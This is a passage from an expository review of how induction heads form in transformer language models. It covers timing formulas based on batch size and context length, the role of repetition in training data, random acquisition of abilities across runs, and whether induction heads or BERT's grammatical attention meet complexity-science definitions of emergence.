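In most of these tasks, the parts of an induction head are useful only in an induction head. In natural text, previous-token heads have other uses, so they can develop before the rest of the circuit. This could shorten the delay before induction heads form and change the order in which their parts develop. In Muşat and colleagues' theory, attention to the previous item develops last. Dong, however, uses the strength of previous-token attention in Pythia models as an early sign of induction, which would work only if that attention developed first.

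Synthetic tasks also reward one skill at a time. A language model learns grammar, facts and spelling while its induction heads form, and this learning changes the representations that an induction head has to match. It also keeps the overall loss falling, which may be why the phase change appears as a small bump in a language model's loss but as a sharp drop in the loss of a small network trained on a synthetic task.

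Context length in the *N*² formula is also hard to translate to ordinary text. *N* is the number of item–label pairs, and in the general version of the task each pair is equally likely to be relevant. Words in real documents tend to recur close together, and Muşat and colleagues suggest that this clustering makes the context effectively shorter. Nobody can yet use the formula to calculate a number of training tokens for ordinary text.

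The networks are simpler too. Most have one or two layers, few heads and no MLPs, and the proofs use idealised versions of training. These simplifications could affect both when a change happens and how sharp it is. Xu found that attention sinks spread through OLMo 1B in a sharp transition. They spread gradually in OLMoE, which has a different architecture but the same training data, and in Pythia 1B, which has an ordinary architecture but different training data. A theory of one architecture trained on one kind of data can't explain such differences.

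## Whether the change can be predicted, and whether it depends on model size

Wei and colleagues call an ability "emergent" only if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and if nobody could have predicted it from the smaller ones. The formation of induction heads seems to meet neither condition. Aoyama and colleagues found that they could use two settings fixed before training to estimate when the heads form, and that knowing the model's size didn't improve the estimate.

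The two settings are the batch size, *B*, and the context length, *C*. *B* is the number of text sequences the model processes for each update to its weights during training, and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence. Each update therefore uses *B* × *C* tokens.

### A formula for the timing

Most of the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained had two layers and 50 million parameters. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 and the context length from 4 to 2,048, and tried some of the same settings on models with 125 million and 350 million parameters. They trained each model on 1 billion tokens of English web text. They also analysed six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

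For each model, they followed the highest prefix-matching score of any head and took the point where the curve first bends upwards as the moment of formation. They left out three models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, in which no induction heads formed. The best fit to the remaining 35 models was

updates until formation = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62)

Multiplying by *B* × *C* gives the amount of text:

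tokens until formation = *e*^13.26 *B*^0.63 *C*^0.38

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, because each update becomes more useful but less than twice as useful.

With a context of 1,024 tokens and a batch size of 16, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With a batch size of 512, it predicts about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. The larger batch therefore takes far fewer updates but far more tokens. Differences in batch size may partly explain why the estimates in earlier studies range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

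For six combinations of settings, the researchers did three runs with different random seeds. The observed figures below are averages over those runs.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates (formula) | Updates (observed) | Tokens (formula) | Tokens (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 16 million | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 27 million | 28 million |
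| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 46 million | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 60 million | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 170 million | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 407 million | 426 million |

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens across all 35 models. That figure makes the formula look better than it is, because both numbers include *B* × *C*, which varies about 4,000-fold between models. Even a formula that gave every model the same number of updates would produce a high correlation. In a fairer test, the researchers fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the number of updates in the other seven. They did this five times, and the formula accounted for 77 to 93% of the variation, which is still very good.

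### No sign of an effect of size

When the researchers added model size to the formula, its estimated effect was almost exactly zero (*p* = 0.97). The 95% confidence interval for a model ten times as large runs from 26% fewer updates to 33% more, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely.

The evidence is weaker for the largest models. All six Pythia models used a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula predicts the change at about 390 updates. The nearest public checkpoints are at 256 and 512 updates, so a sizeable difference between small and large Pythia models could go unnoticed. Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B fit the estimate, since its strongest induction head showed no preference for the right token at 256 updates and a slight one at 512. Nobody has tested the formula on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

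### How repetitive the text has to be

Very short contexts may prevent induction heads from forming because they contain too little repetition. To test this, Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch size and context length fixed and varied the share of training sequences that contained at least one repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the heads stronger but had no significant effect on when they started to form. When only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated pair, no heads formed.

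The researchers then generated artificial text from the pair statistics of real web text and controlled two properties separately. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that have the same next token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, A and E, have the same next token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

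They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. They left repeated tokens out of the first half of each sequence and set the two values only for the second half. Heads formed when both values were high enough, and the boundary was roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

On this curve, the fitted prefix-matching score of the best head is 0.5. The reliability has to be about 89% if 1% of the tokens in the second half are repeats, about 37% if 10% are, and about 20% if half are.

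Reliability matters more than frequency for the formation of induction heads. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 has as many repeated pairs as text with the two values swapped, but induction heads formed only in models trained on the first kind. This makes sense because in the second kind, a head that strongly predicted a repeat would be wrong nine times out of ten.

The boundary doesn't carry over directly to real text. In 64-token sequences from the researchers' web text, about 17% of tokens are repeats and the reliability is about 7%. At that rate of repetition, the boundary would require a reliability of about 30%, yet induction heads did form in models trained on this text with a 64-token context. The comparison is rough because the figures for real text cover whole sequences. Real sequences also vary widely in how much they repeat, whereas all the artificial sequences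 for a given model had the same target values. Models may therefore learn induction heads mostly from the most repetitive real text, as the results of *Mechanistic Data Attribution* suggest.

Repetition alone wasn't enough either. In fully synthetic languages where each token was independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. Some of these models could still copy by other measures, so they may have used a different mechanism. Near the boundary, heads formed in only one of the synthetic languages. Its tokens fell into categories, and it had a few very common tokens and many rare ones, as natural languages do.

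### Do longer contexts help or hurt?

According to the formula, doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by about a third. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found the opposite. They gave small transformers a list of paired tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and the model had to produce its partner. The time until accuracy reached 5% was

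training steps ≈ 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

so doubling the number of pairs made the wait nearly five times as long.

Like Muşat and colleagues, who derived an exponent of 2 for a similar task, they attribute the delay to the useful token getting a smaller share of attention in a longer list while attention is still spread evenly. They suspect their exponent is so high because two attention patterns have to develop together.

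Aoyama and colleagues think the two results reflect different effects of a longer context. A longer context should help by giving the model more tokens to learn from in each update and more repeated pairs, but it should also hurt by making the relevant token harder to find. Their language models seem to have gained more from the extra tokens and repetition than they lost from the harder search.

This explanation fits the design of the recall task. Each sequence has one answer to predict, however long the list is, so extra pairs add distractors but nothing to learn from. In language modelling, every extra token is another prediction to learn from. Zucchet and colleagues also found that repeating the tested pair several times in the list could make learning four times faster. Longer contexts delay learning in both studies when training is measured in tokens instead of updates.

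Lengthening the context may eventually stop helping while still making the search harder. In one set of runs by Aoyama and colleagues, with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, heads seemed to form later at the longest lengths. The researchers don't know whether harder retrieval caused this reversal or whether it would occur with other settings. Their repeated runs also suggest that the benefit shrinks, since increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates by only 11%, when the formula implies 35%.

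If so, the formula will predict that induction heads form too early in models with long contexts. Olsson and colleagues' larger models had contexts of 8,192 tokens and processed about 1 million tokens per step, which implies a batch size of about 128. The formula predicts that induction heads would form in these models at about 370 million tokens, but Olsson and colleagues saw the change begin no earlier than about 1 billion. Context length may not be the only reason, because they also raised the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens, while Aoyama and colleagues raised it over about 10 million.

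### Why training time can look like size

In models with more than one layer, the point in training at which induction heads form depends on the training text and settings, and model size has no detectable effect on it. A model with 7 billion parameters has no induction heads at the start of training, and one with 50 million has them after enough training. The change is therefore not emergence as Wei and colleagues define it.

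The change is also fairly predictable, though only in a limited sense. Aoyama and colleagues derived their formula by observing a known change in dozens of models. A developer can use the formula to estimate when a familiar mechanism will appear, but deriving one like it before 2022 would have required knowing what to look for.

A change that depends only on training time could still look like emergence with scale. Zucchet and colleagues point out that researchers usually plot emergent abilities against total training computation, which is roughly proportional to model size times the number of training steps. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 million parameters on 200 million tokens and one with 500 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, both with a batch size of 512 and a context of 1,024. Since induction heads need about 407 million tokens to form, only the larger model would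 have them, and a graph of the two finished models would make size look like the reason.

Zucchet and colleagues consider it unclear whether the well-known cases of emergence in large models come from longer training, greater capacity or both. Settling this would require comparing models of different sizes at the same point in training, as Aoyama and colleagues did for induction heads.

### Size and the chance of acquiring an ability

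Model size could also affect the odds that a training run acquires an ability. Some of the small Pythia models never learned to repeat a sequence, and the others learned at very different times. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar pattern when models had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Larger models acquired each ability earlier on average.

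*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an article that accompanies the paper, interprets scale as raising the probability that a model acquires an ability. Scale would have this effect if larger models acquired the ability sooner on average, because training stops after a fixed number of steps. Suppose acquisition times across runs follow an exponential distribution, and training stops after 143,000 steps, as it does for Pythia. If small models take 500,000 steps on average, 25% of them will have the ability when training stops. If larger models take 50,000 steps on average, 94% will. A researcher who looks only at finished models will see an ability that small models usually lack and large ones nearly always have.

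Baherwani and colleagues think larger models learn sooner because they have more attention heads, each of which might find the right pattern. They compare the heads to lottery tickets. They tested the idea with a task in which each output depended on 3 of 16 input digits. More heads improved performance even when the model's total width stayed the same, and a model with 128 one-dimensional heads could still solve the task.

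But more heads didn't always help. On a second task, inferring a rule from context, very small heads slowed learning. Adding layers helped on this task but made the first one harder, so the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how likely a model is to learn a given task.

### Why copying seems less predictable than induction heads

These results are hard to reconcile with the timing formula. Completing a repeated word is a standard test of induction, and Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models could do it earlier. Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of size, even when they measured how accurately a model copies random tokens rather than measuring where its heads attend (*p* = 0.86). The time of formation also varied little between their runs with different seeds, with a standard deviation of 2 to 16%.

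The way each group tested its models may explain part of the difference. Aoyama and colleagues averaged over many random tokens, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when a model first got one prompt right, which varied between prompts for the same task. All ten of their 410-million-parameter runs learned the main repetition prompt, but only seven could complete every copying prompt tested.

Baherwani and colleagues speculate that some circuits perform an operation such as copying, while others determine when to apply it, and that the two kinds develop at different rates. If so, induction heads could form on a predictable schedule even if a model's success on a particular prompt still depended on its size and on luck. Nobody has tested this by tracking induction heads and success on particular prompts in the same runs.

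### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, provide much more data on the role of chance, though not on induction heads. In the addition experiment that Berti and colleagues describe, they trained 200 transformers of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Very successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded.

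The smallest model that can learn an ability may therefore be much smaller than the model at which a typical graph shows a jump. A modest rise in the chance of success between two sizes, from 40% to 60%, switches the most common outcome from failure to success.

To check that exact-match scoring hadn't created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues recorded the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. The successes and failures still formed separate clusters.

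They also tested models from the Qwen2.5 family on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so they randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of existing models and continued training, 80 times for each combination of model size and data mixture. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, the scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups, while nearly all the 1.5-billion-parameter models did at least as well as guessing. The weaker group scored close to 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because those models hadn't learned to answer in the required format, so the split may have little to do with knowledge.

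A larger model can also learn a wrong rule more consistently. In another experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two different grammatical rules, only one of which is correct in English. On sentences that distinguish the rules, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

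### What this means for forecasting

If model size affects an ability mainly by changing the chance that a training run acquires it, a forecast for a larger model needs estimates of both that chance and how well the successful runs perform, as Zhao and colleagues argue. Most scaling graphs have a single run at each size, so they can't provide either estimate.

A few failures in small models are weak evidence that an ability requires a large model. If 2% of small runs succeed, ten runs have an 82% chance of all failing, and a researcher would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a success. That many small runs may be affordable, and a rare success could give early warning of what larger models will usually be able to do. But a developer normally trains its largest model only once, so even an accurate estimate of the odds would leave the result uncertain.

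The training loss can't fully replace these estimates. Du and colleagues found that the loss often predicts performance regardless of model size, but the Pythia runs in *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* reached similar training losses at each size but differed greatly in what they could do. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, the overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster, while the loss on MMLU questions split into groups. The loss may predict the average performance of many runs better than that of any one run.

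Measuring a mechanism directly is more informative, but researchers have to know which mechanism to measure. Zucchet and colleagues note that researchers can usually find such measures of progress only after the ability has emerged. Another approach, which both they and Zhao and colleagues credit to Snell and colleagues (2024), is to fine-tune existing models on the task. Some abilities then appear in smaller models than they otherwise would, and the results can help predict whether larger models will acquire the ability without fine-tuning. Researchers can do this without understanding the circuit behind the ability, but they still have to think of the ability in advance and have a test for it.

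## Whether induction heads meet the complex-systems definition of emergence

Induction heads aren't emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition, since they form in small models as well as large ones. Krakauer and colleagues' definition depends on whether a compact description of the network predicts what it does, not on size, surprise or abruptness.

They don't mention induction heads or cite the paper by Olsson and colleagues, so applying their definition to this case takes some interpretation.

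### Five conditions and two kinds of emergence

According to Krakauer and colleagues, the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more generic components produces a new internal organisation that has a short description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation has a new description.
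3. Compression: the system uses compressed internal representations that make it more accurate or efficient.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
5. Generalisation: abilities that arose from one task help with different tasks.

Meeting a single condition can be enough, but they also say that any claim of emergence needs, at minimum, a coarse-grained description that still predicts the system's behaviour.

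They also distinguish two kinds of emergence. One, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence, is found in physics and chemistry, where complex structure can come from many nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. For example, a quartz crystal's electrical properties arise from how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed or selected the atoms to produce them.

"Knowledge-in" emergence occurs in systems that learn or adapt, such as organisms, economies and language models. These systems absorb structured information from a complex environment through a process that adjusts each part individually. Their good performance may therefore reflect only the information they absorbed. People can describe how ordinary software behaves without tracking every bit, but few would call that behavior emergent, because someone designed it.

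For knowledge-in systems, Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence of both the large-scale behaviour and the local mechanism behind it. For a flock of birds, that means showing that the flock avoids obstacles together, and that it does so because each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close to them.

Researchers have both kinds of evidence for induction heads, at least in small models. An induction head also contains very little knowledge about the world. Muşat and colleagues got one to form in a network trained on items and labels that were random vectors, so the training data contained no facts, only a consistent arrangement of items and labels. Training still adjusted the weights towards the task, so the head is a simple knowledge-in case.

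### Scaling and criticality

Induction heads form in two-layer models but not in one-layer models of ordinary width, so adding components produces a new organisation. But Aoyama and colleagues found no sign that size affects when the heads form in models with more than two layers. The circuit also needs the second layer for a particular step, so adding that layer is unlike adding molecules until they behave as a fluid.

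More training might also count as scaling. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a two-layer model first learns which token tends to follow which, then common short sequences, and then induction. Olsson and colleagues saw a similar progression across fully trained models with zero, one and two layers.

The criticality condition, read literally, requires only a rapid change that brings a new organisation, and induction heads fit that well. But Krakauer and colleagues point out that the control variable in a physical transition is usually a single quantity, such as temperature, while the horizontal axis of a language-model graph represents an enormous number of interdependent changes in the data, the weights or both. Training time also combines many such changes.

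Krakauer and colleagues are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a convolutional network, a type often used for images. A statistical property of the network's weights changes mathematical form at the same point as a peak in the loss. This suggests they would also want to see a measured reorganisation inside a language model, not just a steep curve.

In at least one model, the in-context learning curve has no visible flat stretch before it rises. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a 20-layer model in which later tokens became easier to predict than early ones from the start of training. But the checkpoints, saved every 200 steps, may have been too far apart to show a flat stretch. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues implies that induction heads form after about 390 steps with Pythia's large batches. If this model's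 batches were similarly large, the whole change could have happened within the first few checkpoints.

### New bases and new tasks

A basis here is a small set of elements that combine to describe a much larger set of data. The induction circuit doesn't clearly create one. In the standard two-layer transformer that Muşat and colleagues examined, only four parts of the residual stream were ever active. One held the original tokens and positions, another held what the first head had copied, and the remaining two held what the second head had copied from each of the first two.

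The previous-token head gives the model a new place to store information, but it stores only another copy of the same tokens there. That seems too little to count as a new alphabet. Function vectors, which represent whole tasks, are a better candidate.

The case that induction heads generalise is stronger. They form during training on ordinary text but also work on random sequences unlike anything in that text. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens has about 4.3 billion possible pairs, and a single rule covers all of them.

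Krakauer and colleagues require more than this, because they define generalisation as success in situations that differ *qualitatively* from what the system has met before. A random sequence is a new kind of text, but the model is still copying. The evidence that the same heads help with other tasks, such as translation, is mostly anecdotal, and models trained with HAPAX learned abstractive tasks even though they copied much less.

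Even when copying, induction heads can specialise in particular kinds of text. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied two induction heads in a small model and found that one was partly specialised for computer code. Removing that head worsened predictions most on repeated text with punctuation and special characters. Although the copying rule applies to any pair of tokens, a given head may not apply it equally well to all text.

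### Is the compression in the model?

The main reason to call induction heads emergent is that their rule is short. Someone who knows the rule can predict much of a model's copying, including the mistake at "Mrs Potter", without looking at the weights. They don't need to know which heads are responsible, because the ability can persist while some heads stop contributing and others replace them.

But the rule is incomplete, and the standard account recovered only about a third of the heads' contribution in the stricter of Redwood's tests. A short description in a research paper is also different from a compressed representation that the model uses. Krakauer and colleagues find compression most convincing when a system operates directly on the compressed variables to make better inferences.

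Krakauer and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a transformer in which researchers found an internal representation of the Othello board, even though it was trained only on sequences of legal moves. They treat this case cautiously because a later analysis described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and because there was only weak evidence that the representation caused the network to predict legal moves.

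Experiments that change or remove induction heads give better evidence of a causal role than there is in this example, at least for copying. An idealised induction head also uses a compressed variable, which is whether the token before a given position matches the current one. Where the head attends depends on that match, regardless of which token it is. Real heads come only fairly close to this ideal.

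Measuring a model's complexity is a more direct test because it doesn't rely on a description that researchers have written. Hoogland and colleagues measured it with the local learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. The coefficient roughly reflects how many of a model's weights must be set precisely to keep the loss low.

Suppose a model has three weights and, close to their current values, its loss behaves like

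loss = *w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃²

A lower coefficient means a simpler model. Here, changing any of the three weights raises the loss, and each weight contributes ½ to the coefficient, for a total of 1.5. If *w*₃ had no effect on the loss, the coefficient would be 1. If the loss depended on *w*₃⁴ instead of *w*₃², small changes to *w*₃ would raise the loss less, and *w*₃ would contribute ¼.

Nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly for a real transformer. Researchers estimate it by making small random changes to the weights, while pulling them back towards their starting point, and measuring how much the loss rises:

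estimated complexity = *nβ* × (average loss with changed weights − original loss)

Here *nβ* is a scaling factor. Hoogland and colleagues applied this method to checkpoints of a two-layer model with no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, and then looked at what the model learned in each stage.

| Training steps | Main development | Change in loss | Change in estimated complexity |
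|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.6 |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | −0.34 | +1.8 |

The model's complexity fell slightly while its previous-token heads formed, then rose by more than five times that amount while its induction heads formed. Over the two stages together it rose by about 7, whereas it should have fallen if the new circuit had replaced a large store of memorised patterns with one rule. This doesn't rule out compression, because a model can keep most of what it has memorised and add a short rule, which still takes some weights to implement.

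The small fall in complexity appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds, so it probably isn't noise. Hoogland and colleagues don't know what caused it but suggest that it may have to do with how heads interact. The complexity estimate also fell in a one-layer model, between steps 400 and 900, before a bump in the loss, so such a fall isn't unique to induction.

The theory behind these estimates assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is usually false during training. The boundaries between stages also depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that changes in complexity cause new structures to form.

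A simple part can also form inside a model that is becoming more complex overall. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the coefficient for each attention head separately, by changing only that head's weights. The heads had similar complexity early in training and then diverged. By the end, second-layer heads that follow simple algorithms, such as induction or matching brackets, had low values. Heads that had memorised common token sequences had higher values, which tended to increase with the number of sequences memorised. Wang and colleagues trust the order of these estimates more than their exact values.

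This is the best evidence that the compression is in the network, not just in the researchers' description. At step 8,500, the heads that became induction heads had also been helping to predict simple token sequences, but they had taken on other roles by the end of training, which looks like a reorganisation rather than just an addition. But the evidence comes from small models without MLPs, and a head that is simple by this measure doesn't make in-context learning as a whole simple.

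### A program that works only when complete

Krakauer and colleagues object that a program doesn't become emergent just because its performance jumps when the last piece is added. This objection is part of a wider worry about language models. Human text contains so much information about the world that training on it could amount to programming a network with one ability after another. In the extreme case, the network would have an internal counterpart for every detail of its environment, and would neither need nor form a coarse-grained model.

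The objection fits induction heads closely. If they form abruptly because their parts are of little use separately, the abruptness isn't evidence of emergence. Training also directly rewards copying, so induction isn't an unintended by-product like the electrical properties of quartz.

Krakauer and colleagues treat training much like engineering, as a process that pushes a system towards a target, so the fact that nobody wrote the induction program isn't enough to show that induction heads are emergent.

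A better reply is that the objection applies to the jump, not to the structure that the jump completes. An induction head is also very different from the extreme case of storing a separate entry for each token pair, since it applies one rule to billions of pairs. By this argument, induction heads qualify as emergent through compression and, to a lesser degree, generalisation, and would qualify just as well if they had formed slowly.

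This reply succeeds, but it gives up the feature that made induction heads seem emergent and makes emergence hard to distinguish from learning a compact algorithm. The rotation method that small networks learn for modular addition would also count as emergent. A pocket calculator uses efficient algorithms too, yet Krakauer and colleagues call its functions engineered rather than emergent. The main difference is that people designed the calculator, while networks learn the induction rule during training.

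Krakauer and colleagues say that familiar ideas such as learning and compression adequately describe most features of language models. This is largely true of induction heads too. Calling them emergent adds a more specific claim, that one can predict the model's copying from the rule without using the weights. That claim holds only to the extent that the rule's predictions are accurate.

### Sudden grammatical structure in BERT

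Krakauer and colleagues do name a candidate for emergence in a language model. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied how BERT learns grammar. BERT is a masked language model, meaning it learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. During training, some of its attention heads begin to specialise in grammatical relations. One head might attend to the adjectives that modify a noun, and another to a verb's direct object.

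Chen and colleagues trained the model three times with different seeds. They measured how well its attention matched the grammatical links in 1,000 annotated newspaper documents. To test its grammar, they used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence in each pair is acceptable. The model is right if it scores the acceptable one higher, so random guessing would get 50%.

The loss dropped steeply over a period of 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Attention to grammatical neighbours jumped at the start of this period, and BLiMP scores began to rise sharply soon afterwards. Both changes also appeared with continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them.

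The researchers also tracked intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the model's internal representations occupy. It fell for most of training, especially steeply just before the jump in attention, but rose between that jump and the improvement in BLiMP scores. Hoogland and colleagues' small transformer also became simpler before it became more complex, though by a different measure of complexity.

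To test whether the attention pattern mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive *λ* discourages the pattern and a negative one encourages it. The averages below are over three seeds after 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens. (The paper gives 13 million tokens, which doesn't match its batch size.) GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers trained each model further.

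| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Ordinary loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% |

Discouraging the pattern throughout training removed both jumps. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar, which seems too strong. The model trained this way still scored 67% on BLiMP, keeping about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, and they acknowledge that it eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. Encouraging the pattern didn't improve BLiMP scores, and the strength of the pattern didn't correlate with ability across random seeds.

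The penalty discourages attention between linked words regardless of what the model uses it for, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with grammar.

When the researchers penalized the grammatical pattern, the model adopted another strategy at about step 6,000. If they removed the penalty well before then, the pattern could still form, but after longer suppression it no longer appeared suddenly. Removing the penalty while the model was adopting the other strategy gave the worst results. Brief suppression had a small benefit, but this was no longer statistically significant with longer training.

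Krakauer and colleagues present the jumps in the BERT models as a candidate for emergence through scaling. But the models all had the same architecture and size, and the jumps happened during training. If more training counts as scaling here, it should count for induction heads too.

Researchers also understand the induction circuit better than BERT's grammatical structure. The account of induction heads covers both where they attend and what they copy, while the evidence from BERT shows that its heads attend to grammatical neighbours but not how they use the information. The BERT evidence is broader, since BLiMP covers many grammatical phenomena and the best-established function of induction heads is copying. But if the sudden appearance of grammatical structure in BERT is a reasonable candidate for emergence, induction heads are at least as good a candidate.
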